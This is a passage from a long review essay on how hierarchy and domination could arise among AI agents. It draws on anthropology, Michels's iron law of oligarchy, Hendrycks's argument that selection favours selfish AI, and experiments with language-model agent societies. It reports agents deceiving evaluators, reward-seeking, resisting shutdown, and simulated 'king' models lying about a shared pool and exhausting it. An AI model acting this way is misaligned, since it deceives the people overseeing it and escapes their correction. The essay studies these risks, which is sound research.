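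The weak can join forces more easily when they all know who is overreaching. The !Kung can see how much meat a hunter brings home. Public logs could give artificial agents even better information, and in Gavrilets's simulations, helping the weaker side evolved more easily when individuals could judge strength accurately. Without such logs, an agent could hide how much computing power it has or split it among many names. In Anthropic's market experiment, the people with the weaker negotiating agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and people who don't notice a disadvantage have no reason to form a coalition against it.

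Rachum and colleagues suggest that an agent that takes account of how others learn could manipulate them into ranking it higher. The weak could use the same ability to teach a dominant agent that it gains nothing by pressing. Rachum and colleagues leave testing this kind of learning to future work. To test whether learning agents would form coalitions, researchers could let a third agent watch each game of Chicken and give up a small reward to punish whichever agent pressed. If the agents learned to punish and the strict rankings disappeared, selfish learning would have produced something close to Boehm's coalitions.

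## Leadership that followers accept, and when it becomes control

A group that could stop a would-be ruler may still choose to follow a leader. Suppose ten agents each save their work in one of two file formats, and the work is useless unless they all pick the same one. If each agent tosses a coin, all ten match once in 512 attempts on average. If one agent announces a format and the others copy it, they match every time. When the same agent always makes the announcement, the group has a lasting hierarchy, but the leader gains no more than anyone else and doesn't need to threaten anybody.

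The same arrangement can also benefit the leader at the followers' expense. Suppose format A gives every agent 1, while format B gives the leader 5 and the others 0.5 each. The others will still follow a leader that announces B, because a follower that refuses gets nothing. The more a group needs a leader, the more the leader can take before the followers would be better off without one.

Archaeologists similarly distinguish leaders who rely on their group's support from self-interested leaders who rely on allies elsewhere and on wealth that is easy to concentrate. *Burying power*, a study of a prehistoric burial in Jordan, calls this division a strong simplification. One kind of leader can also turn into the other.

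### From useful leaders to despots

Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, tried to explain how small, fairly equal groups of foragers gave way to large groups under despots. They combined theories based on coercion, which don't explain why people who could resist a despot began to follow one, with theories based on the benefits of leadership, which don't explain why followers later put up with so much inequality.

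Powers and Lehmann's simulation has 50 patches of land. Each individual inherits a preference for having a leader or for doing without one, and on each patch the simulation picks a leader at random from those who want one. Each group then tries to produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation system. A group of *n* individuals succeeds with probability e^(−γ*n*), where γ sets how quickly coordination gets harder as the group grows. They set γ to 0.01 for groups with a leader and varied it for groups without one.

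| Group size | With a leader | Without a leader, γ = 0.02 | Without a leader, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 14% |
| 40 | 67% | 45% | 2% |
| 80 | 45% | 20% | 0.03% |

The leader keeps part of any surplus, which gives it more offspring, and the rest lets the group grow. In a group of 20 with the last column's odds, a leader could keep 80% of the surplus and its followers would still expect more than they would get without a leader. With the middle column's odds, they would be worse off even if the leader kept only 30%. So in the simulations, the preference for a leader spread with the last column's odds but not with the middle column's.

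Growth then made the change hard to reverse. Leaderless groups settled at about 40 individuals, while groups with leaders reached about 80 when moving away was safe. Individuals who accept leaders compete for land with those who reject them. By the model's equations, a lone individual who rejects leaders has about 1.2 offspring among 20 neighbours who follow a leader, but only about 0.6 among 80. Rejection of leaders can therefore spread again in small hierarchical groups but dies out in large ones. When Powers and Lehmann limited how much a surplus could enlarge a group, hierarchies still appeared but did not last.

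How much leaders took depended on how dangerous it was to leave. Followers' offspring could move to another patch if the leader took more than they would tolerate, but some died on the way. When moving was safe, leaders that took too much lost followers, and smaller groups produced less surplus, so leaders evolved to share. When moving was dangerous, tolerant followers left more descendants than those that moved readily, and leaders evolved to keep more. Despotism thus evolved only when growth had removed the option of living without a leader and moving to another leader was dangerous. Leaders also kept more when Powers and Lehmann raised the maximum reproductive advantage a leader could get from the surplus, which they treat as a measure of how little followers can resist.

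Powers and Lehmann say that followers accept despotism voluntarily, because those who tolerate it outcompete those who don't. This is a weak sense of "voluntary". A follower who stays only because the journey out would probably kill them meets one of Blunt's conditions for domination, even if the leader has never used force. Followers in the model also cannot join together to remove a leader, whereas foragers did this through levelling coalitions.

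Some historical cases fit the model. In Peru, early states formed in narrow farming valleys that were hard to leave, while states developed less readily in the Amazon basin, where farmland was plentiful. Deserts on both sides of the Nile similarly made it hard for Egyptian farmers to escape the pharaohs. At the Purrón Dam in Mexico, a faction seeking leadership organised an irrigation system. The population grew, the faction then led the building of a larger dam, and inequality grew as well.

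These cases show that the explanation is plausible, but they don't record the intermediate steps. Archaeology Magazine's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014) quotes Boehm as saying that researchers have good descriptions of before and after, "but not anything during the actual transition."

Even a powerful leader may be replaceable. Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) simulated groups with no leader, with changing leaders and with one long-term leader in *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*. In groups with changing leaders, a newcomer can displace the leader, a pattern they call "riches-to-rags". They connect the shifts between these arrangements to technologies such as food storage and weapons, which let one individual control large quantities of resources. In Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy*, Powers said that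 leaders in modern democracies rarely become despots because people can remove them more easily.

### The iron law of oligarchy

The right to remove a leader may give followers little power in practice. In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even organisations devoted to equality end up under the control of a few. He studied mainly European socialist parties and trade unions. His argument, which became known as the iron law of oligarchy, has four main steps.

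The ten thousand members of an organisation can't meet whenever a decision is needed, so they appoint delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. One early league of Italian farm workers required its chief to win four-fifths of the votes and its negotiators to have a written authorisation signed by every member. Many early English unions rotated delegates or chose them by lot.

**Expertise.** As the work becomes more complicated, it requires knowledge of law, finance and negotiation, so rotating leaders no longer works. Leaders gain experience that ordinary members lack and become hard to replace. They can exploit this by threatening to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned after a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

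**Control of information.** Party leaders know the rules of meetings and how to word a motion so that it passes. They can press critics within the party to write only for newspapers the leadership controls. In parts of Germany, local socialist leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and members often didn't notice.

Leaders have an interest in staying in office. People who have held an office for a long time come to regard it as their own property, and losing it may mean returning to manual work. Of 141 students who attended the German socialists' school for officials in 1910–11, 40 went back to manual labour, and Michels observed that such people tended to resent the party. Even rival leaders unite against the members when their position is in danger.

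Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He thought oligarchy could develop even if leaders were not selfish at first. In his account, the first leaders emerge spontaneously and work unpaid, and oligarchy arises mainly because the organisation can't function without them. Their interest in keeping power comes later and makes oligarchy harder to reverse.

The first two steps convincingly explain why large organisations have leaders, but they don't show that members can't control those leaders. To argue that, Michels relied partly on the claim that the masses are incurably incompetent and on crude generalisations about the German character, which are much weaker than his observations about meetings and newspapers. He also qualified his law, conceding that parties can change their leaders even if they can't do without them, and that education makes people better at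 controlling their leaders.

### A union that kept its opposition

The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, a large North American printers' union. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset (1988) recalled choosing it because it had an elaborate democratic system, which seemed to contradict Michels. He studied it with Martin Trow and James Coleman in the early 1950s, and they published *Union Democracy* in 1956. Two established parties competed for control of the union. The researchers surveyed 434 members in New York, selecting whole printing shops instead of individuals so that they could compare similar men in different surroundings. Lipset concluded from the union's existence that the iron law had exceptions.

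A permanent opposition weakens several of Michels's steps. It gives members a second source of information and a group of experienced people ready to take over, so the current leaders are no longer indispensable. But the opposition alone does not explain why this union was different. According to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, Lipset, Trow and Coleman attributed its democracy to a combination of causes, including the history of the printing industry, the status and culture of printers, and fair access to political resources. Their method compared two factors at a time and couldn't measure how much each contributed.

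The union shows that not every organisation becomes an oligarchy, but most still might. *The “Iron Law of Oligarchy” in the Athenian Polis … and Today* (2009) adds another exception, ancient Athens, and attributes it to the participation of all male citizens in running the city. Women and slaves had no part in this, so Athens limited oligarchy among male citizens but left other people under their control.

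For copies of one AI model, Michels's second step may depend less on talent than on records. An experienced coordinator knows things that a fresh copy doesn't, but the group can easily replace the coordinator if it can give the coordinator's records to another copy. If the coordinator alone controls those records, it is as hard to replace as any party leader.

### Giving language models a rank

Rank can also come from a label alone. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a 1972 experiment in which US Air Force members deferred more to partners they believed had a higher rank. Two language models read the same film review, and each rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Barkett then told each model its partner's supposed status and rating, and let it revise its own rating. He counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than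 0.01 towards its partner's.

Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and others combined it with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The instructions either described one model as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee, gave both equal status, or assigned no status. Each row below covers about 500 trials.

| Pair and labels | First model defers | Second model defers |
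|---|---|---|
| Two copies, first is senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies, equal status | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Stronger and weaker model, stronger is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Stronger and weaker model, equal status | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Stronger and weaker model, no status given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Stronger and weaker model, weaker is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Among identical copies, the labels alone produced a gap of 35 percentage points. Neither copy had anything to gain from being senior, so self-interest did not produce this ranking. It seems to have come mostly from obedience to the instructions, which explicitly gave the senior model's judgement precedence. In an earlier pilot that mentioned only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant.

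Barkett also concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, because GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 77.9% of trials with a stronger partner, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred in only 44.1% of trials with a copy of itself. This comparison is unconvincing. When the two models had equal status labels, the stronger deferred almost as often as the weaker, so capability produced hardly any ranking. A simpler explanation is that a model could defer only if the two first ratings differed. Two copies of one model probably agreed more often than two different models did, so they would have had fewer chances to defer. GPT-3.5-turbo also deferred at nearly the same rate whatever its label, so it may just have ignored the labels.

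The experiment used one task and two models from one company, both much less capable than the models of late 2026. Each pair met only once, so the results don't show whether a ranking would last. The models' training data also almost certainly included descriptions of the original research.

### One agent responsible for the whole

A hierarchy can improve a team's results for everyone in it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that all ran on the same Claude model and shared a goal. The teams started with a hierarchy, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

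One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment, that alone brought the average across all 100 patients to $1,080. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using the model Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

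Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. To counter this, the researchers had the manager make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. They also tried having the manager write a document of safety requirements for the system. The second task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation while attracting many views. The table shows the effect of each change on safety scores across all five models, in percentage points relative to the ordinary team.

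| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

A safety lead alone made a large difference in the first task but hardly any in the second. The combination was the most reliable. Testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task but only 16% in the other, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result much better. These shares are correlations, because the researchers assigned the roles but not the behaviour.

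More hierarchy did not generally help. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, a flat team of eleven Claude Opus 4.7 agents scored 0.81 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale when the instructions put business first. A twelve-agent team with a partner and four managers scored 0.95 points below the single agent. But the two teams switched places when Srinivasan and colleagues compared only the four scenarios with complete data, so neither structure was clearly safer.

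The safety lead had real power over others because it could rewrite their work without their agreement. It held this power to serve the shared task, and the experiment didn't separately reward it for ruling. The study doesn't show what a lead with its own interests would do with the same permissions.

### Roles that agents work out themselves

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided that there would be ranks. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, assigned none. In groups of ten, agents running on the same model each guessed a number, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted in the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target. Agents given different personalities behaved in consistently different ways, and when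 they were also told to think about what the others might do, they complemented each other. The agents had stable roles but no ranking, because none could direct another.

Agents can also create a chain of command themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents organised themselves into a hierarchy in July 2026, under a coordinator that assigned jobs.

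When near-identical agents work towards the same result, a chain of command is weak evidence of self-interest, since an agent that cared only about that result could have good reason to give or follow orders. It would be better evidence if a coordinator withheld its records from a successor, or held on to its position when another agent could do the job better.

Agents that share an aim can still be dominated. Like the kind master, a coordinator with unchecked power over the others dominates them even if it sincerely works for the common goal.

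## Whether natural selection makes AI systems selfish

A coordinator that sincerely works for the common goal may still be succeeded by a less scrupulous one. If developers and users copy self-serving agents more often than public-spirited ones, self-serving agents will become common even if nobody set out to build them. Zador and LeCun expected AI systems to have no drive to dominate because they did not evolve. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks evolution will shape AI systems too.

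### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, and adds a claim about what selection tends to produce:

1. AI agents vary. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so there will be many agents with different goals, abilities and constraints.
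2. New agents resemble earlier ones. This doesn't require exact copying, since developers also reuse designs and training data and imitate their rivals.
3. Some versions spread more than others.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
5. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three premises, which are also true of web browsers. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. Hendrycks's examples include male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, because the more violent lions would have more offspring.

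Hendrycks compares a company that tells its AI agent never to break the law with one that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that is profitable and it is unlikely to be caught. It may rarely do so, but it will earn slightly more on average, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that is deeply embedded in a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove.

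The Price equation, on which Hendrycks relies, describes this process for any trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/⟨*f*⟩, *z*) + average change in transmission.

Here *z* measures the trait, *f* is how often a design reproduces, and ⟨*f*⟩ is the average of *f*. The covariance is positive if designs with more of the trait reproduce more. The last term measures how the trait differs between designs and their successors, giving more weight to designs that reproduce more.

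Suppose half of all agents cut corners, and these agents reproduce 1.2 times as often as the others. If successors are identical to their predecessors and nothing counteracts this small advantage, the corner-cutters make up 55% of agents after one generation and 86% after ten.

### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. By this standard, an AI system that automates someone's job is often acting selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. This behaviour counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

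A program can therefore be selfish in Hendrycks's sense while caring only about its user. An agent that cares only about itself can also spread poorly, for example if its customers get annoyed and replace it. So a design's spread is not evidence that it ignores the interests of others.

The step from selfishness to domination is even larger. Hendrycks describes how Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer, which had become slow and incompatible with many websites. Chrome did this without controlling other browsers. Selection would favour domination only if designs that controlled others reproduced more than designs that traded with them, avoided them or did better work. Hendrycks's argument is also mainly about what AI systems will do to humans, so it doesn't establish how they will rank among themselves.

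### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters because the traits we should expect depend on who controls reproduction.

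So far, humans decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Developers also try to remove selfish or deceptive behaviour when they find it. This may give a system a reason to be useful and docile, and it at least makes useful, docile systems more likely to survive. Ideas pass freely between companies, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch, so AI development is much less blind than the evolution of lions.

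Repairs of this kind belong to the last term of the Price equation. If developers correct a tenth of the corner-cutters' successors in every generation, the corner-cutters no longer take over but settle at 40% of the population. If developers correct a fifth, corner-cutting dies out. The dispute is therefore partly about how large an advantage selfish behaviour brings and how much of it developers find.

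Boudry and Friederich consider what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Like Hendrycks, they would expect many generations of such competition to produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they doubt that even independent AI systems would leave their evolution to blind selection, since intelligent systems could plan their successors. That ability is less reassuring for everyone else, because a system could also plan successors that are better at taking resources.

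Humans can also have only partial control over how AI systems reproduce. AI systems already help to design the next generation, and Harris models a future in which they design all of it and humans decide only how much computing power each design receives. In that model, the most successful design today may not be the most successful in the long run. A design that triples its numbers once, but whose successors only replace themselves, will fall behind one that doubles in every generation.

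Domestication also doesn't make an animal harmless. People have bred some dogs to fight other animals, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could likewise breed lethal AI systems that remain fully under its control. This matters for hierarchies among artificial agents because an agent can be docile towards its owner and ruthless towards every other agent, if that is what the owner wants.

### Competition between firms

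Hendrycks expects breeders to lose control mainly because of competition. A company that checks every decision its agents make will be slower than one that doesn't. After months without a serious error, it will probably reduce its checks and give its agents broader tasks, access to bank accounts and control over other agents. Companies that don't will lose business to those that do. Hendrycks sees a similar pattern in the history of AI, where developers replaced programs whose rules they could inspect with neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand.

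Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and ways to fail, but they see no reason why this would favour selfishness in particular. In a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry adds that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers.

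The airline comparison works because passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves. When an agent bargains on someone's behalf, its aggression mostly harms other people. A buyer whose agent pushes every seller down to the lowest possible price has no reason to replace it with a kinder one. Even when customers select agents as breeders would, they may therefore favour agents that are honest with them and exploit everybody else, unless the sellers can refuse to deal with such agents or a regulator stops them.

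### Breeding for the appearance of docility

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks warns that training which rewards answers people believe to be true also rewards false answers that people believe. More generally, a product that only seems useful may spread as widely as one that is useful.

Harris gives this worry a mathematical form. Suppose a design's reproduction depends on its real ability plus whatever it gains by deceiving human evaluators. Consider four designs with an ability of 1 or 2, each in an honest version and a deceptive version that gains 1 more. If the four begin equally common and each reproduces in proportion to its total, this happens:

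| Design | Reproduction rate | Share at the start | Share after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, honest | 1 | 25% | less than 0.01% |
| More able, honest | 2 | 25% | 1.7% |
| Less able, deceptive | 2 | 25% | 1.7% |
| More able, deceptive | 3 | 25% | 96.6% |

Customers would see steady improvement, because ability really does increase. Deception increases with it.

Harris's general result needs further assumptions, including a limit on how fast any design can reproduce and a minimum chance that each design produces a "locked" copy of itself. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and their responses to what humans do. Harris suggests that basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement might reduce the problem. That would make it harder for systems to succeed by flattering human judges, but an objective test can still reward exploitation.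 For example, an agent tested on trading profit can raise its score by cheating its partners.

Boudry and Friederich object that arguments from deception may be circular, since an AI system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The objection has some force against accounts of scheming machines, but less against Harris's model. A system may learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear because such answers score well, even if it has no concern for its own survival.

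Selecting for a motive is also hard. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that very different motives can all lead to behaviour that training rewards. An agent that wants to help and one that only wants a high score may act identically in every test. Selection then doesn't favour either, and the mix of motives after training depends largely on the mix before it. Selfish agents could therefore survive domestication, but they would become more common only if selfishness gave them an advantage in some situation and the breeder failed to notice.

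### Copies, reputations and rival groups

Biologists know several mechanisms by which natural selection can favour cooperation, although the lion example suggests that it always selects against kindness. Hendrycks concludes that these mechanisms are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards humans and may even backfire. They could have quite different effects on how AI systems treat each other.

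**Kin selection** favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 that a gene for helping tends to spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the helper and the recipient, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *c* is what the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the helper loses. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so helping can spread whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. A worker bee that dies defending its hive can help its genes spread, and a program that shuts itself down to free memory for its copies could help its code spread in the same way.

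However, relatedness in Hamilton's rule is measured relative to competitors, so if copies of one model compete only with each other, helping a copy does nothing to make the model more common. Copies can also have opposing tasks. In the two runs of Anthropic's market where every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the same model negotiated both sides of each deal. Kin selection explains why helpful copies might spread, but an agent that already exists and serves only its task has no reason to favor another copy.

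When copies of an AI system help one another, outsiders may be worse off. Ants cooperate closely within their colony and often attack neighbouring colonies. A large group of copies could similarly act as one party in a conflict.

**Reciprocity** can favor cooperation even between unrelated agents. Tit-for-tat does this when the same two agents meet repeatedly, and reputation can do it among agents that rarely meet twice. Suppose giving up 1 unit provides 2 to someone else, and others give in return only to those they know to be generous. Giving then benefits the giver on average if the chance of such a return is above one half. Public records could raise that chance, while easily created new identities would lower it. Reciprocity protects only agents that have something to offer in return, so it does little for one whose work a stronger agent can easily do itself.

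Competition between groups can favour cooperation even when exploiters do better inside every group. Suppose one group has 80 cooperators and 20 exploiters, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 exploiters. An exploiter leaves on average 1 successor plus 4 times the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator leaves 1 fewer than an exploiter in the same group. After one generation, the share of cooperators falls from 80% to about 75% in the first group and from 20% to 10% in the second, but rises from 50% to about 54% overall because the first group leaves more successors.

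| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 256 of 340 (75%) |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 272 of 500 (54%) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises overall, because the more cooperative group grows faster. The overall rise can't last long if the groups stay separate, since exploiters would gradually take over each of them. For it to continue, new groups have to keep forming, and cooperators have to tend to end up together.

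Customers may create this kind of selection when they choose whole teams of agents, because a team whose members sabotage each other will do poor work and lose its contract. If a company instead keeps the highest-scoring agent from each team, it selects for agents that take credit from their teammates. Either method may favour aggression towards other teams.

### Strategies that language models wrote

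Researchers can observe this kind of selection in simulations with language models, though they choose the rules. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues had language models write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then simulated populations in which strategies that earned more became more common. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which language model had written them.

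This result fits the earlier finding that an extorter's success depends on who else is in the population. It is weaker evidence about what agents would do without instructions, because the researchers asked the agents to be aggressive.

An older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Vallinder and Hughes, used selection over generations of agents. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program paired the agents, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. Donors had some information about the recipient's past behavior. At the end of each generation, the half of the agents with the most units survived, and new agents received strategies from earlier agents before writing their own.

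This rule penalises unconditional generosity, because a gift of 1 unit puts the donor 3 units further behind the recipient and survival depends on being ahead of others. Agents knew the rule and were instructed to maximise their own units. Even so, exploiters did not win everywhere, and the results of the same rule depended on which model wrote the strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative and earned more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those of GPT-4o.

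The models are now more than two years old, so we can infer little about current systems from their ranking. In both simulations, an agent could earn more by exploiting others but could not take control of them, so neither experiment tested whether selection produces domination.

### What spreads during training

Reinforcement learning is also a kind of selection, but it acts on behaviours within one model. Developers choose the scoring rule, although they may not foresee everything it rewards.

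The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict this process. The prediction depends on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning starts and how much better it scores than the alternatives. A behaviour with frequency *p* has log-odds of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In each batch of training, the log-odds change by roughly a learning constant times *g*, the behaviour's scoring advantage in standard deviations.

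Suppose the learning constant is 0.01 and *g* stays at 1. After 500 batches the log-odds rise by 5, so a behaviour that began at 1% reaches 60%, while one that began at 0.001% is still below 0.2%. If *g* is −1 instead, the behaviour that began at 1% falls to about 0.007%.

The researchers estimated the learning constant from a single run. Across 318 runs, the equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would increase correlated at 0.79 with the actual increases. The equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different scoring rules. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the breeder's criteria matter more than any general tendency towards selfishness. But it also supports Hendrycks, because misbehaviour does spread if the scoring rule happens to favour it.

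Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They predict that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and provides it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis.

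An invented example shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a trick that works on only one task starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, which works on every task. Each batch in which a strategy works makes it 2% more common relative to strategies that fail. If all 500 batches use the trick's task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the batches are split evenly among ten tasks, each with its own such trick, each trick grows in only 50 batches while reward-seeking grows in all 500 and ends up about seven times as common as each trick.

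Whether this happens in real models is unsettled. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and used made-up documents to teach them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or another authority wanted something else. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication did not find the effect, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results did not match.

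A reward-seeking model is self-interested in the sense that it pursues its own reward, but how it treats other agents depends on whether its grader scores it only on its own profit or also on theirs.

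## Experiments with societies of language-model agents

Researchers can switch a language-model agent between selfish and unselfish goals by changing one line of its instructions. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Energy Society*, telling each agent to maximise its own energy in half of the runs and the total energy of all agents in the other half. Most other experiments define the agents' motives much less clearly, so it is hard to tell whether self-interest caused the results. In many of them, the researchers also built the hierarchy themselves.

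### One economy with two goals

The five agents, each running on a different small language model, interacted for up to 30 rounds. Agents lost energy whenever they generated text, and larger models lost more. They gained energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy shut down and could restart only if another agent donated some. Each round, before any decisions were made, each agent recommended an action to every other agent.

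| Model | Rounds active, selfish goal | Rounds active, shared goal | Share of actions spent donating, shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

The selfish agents never donated energy. The two larger models shut down in every run, and no other agent revived them. Agents with the shared goal revived them repeatedly, and some donors then ran out of energy. The donations did not leave the group with more energy. The three small models earned more energy than they spent when they had selfish goals, but every model spent more than it earned when they had the shared goal.

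Survival was therefore very unequal when agents were self-interested, but the small models let the large ones shut down rather than controlling them. The inequality also depended on a surcharge for running larger models. When the researchers removed it, no agent shut down under either goal.

In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in total, and only with the selfish goal. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents rarely choose destructive interference. But sabotage used up the agent's turn and brought it no energy, so a purely self-interested agent had little reason to try it, which made this more a test of spite than of domination.

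Selfish agents more often advised several others to attempt the same question while planning to avoid it themselves, so that the others would have to split the reward. Some also asked for donations. However, no agent could take another's energy or force another to follow its advice, so domination could hardly arise.

Rivalry can also damage a resource that everyone needs. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues found that groups sharing resources in four simulated settings did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A single agent avoids the rivalry, but everyone then depends on it. If nobody can check that agent, it dominates the group even though the group does better.

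### A king over a shared pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied what happens when one agent has more power over a common-pool resource, a shared stock that renews itself but that anyone's overuse can exhaust. In this simulation, called SovSim, four copies of the same language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone and the game ends. In each round, an agent earns

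(the amount it takes)/3 + (the amount left in the pool)/4.

An agent that takes one more dollar gains 1/3 and loses 1/4, for a net gain of 1/12 in that round, while each of the other three loses 1/4. If the agents leave at least $60, the pool is full again in the next round.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take at most $30 each. In the boss version, three "workers" choose first, and the boss sees their choices before taking up to $30. In the king version, the king also moves last, after three "peasants", but can take everything that remains. In the final version, the peasants can't see how much is in the pool. The king tells them the amount before they choose, and may lie.

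Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models.

| Version | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds | Average fall in a model's survival rate, compared with the equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 52 of 55 | – |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | 34.5% |
| King | 15 of 55 | 72.7% |
| King who can misreport the pool | 7 of 55 | 87.3% |

### Greedy kings that made themselves poorer

These collapses don't seem to be explained by self-interest alone, because a king that ruins the pool usually hurts itself too. If the peasants take nothing in round one and the king takes all $120, the king earns 40, everyone else earns nothing, and the game ends. The results imply that this happened in every run with Grok 4.1 as a king who could lie.

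In the equal version, four agents that take $15 each leave $60 in the pool and earn 20 each per round. If they do this for eleven rounds and take $30 each in the last, they end up with 230 each. Three of the models averaged exactly 230, and the more restrained GPT-4o averaged 263. The king that took everything therefore earned about a sixth of what it could have earned as one of four equals.

The last two rows of the table show that a patient king could do even better by leaving $60 in the pool each round until the final one, then taking whatever remains.

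| What the agents do | King's total | Each other agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| King takes the whole pool in round one | 40 | 0 |
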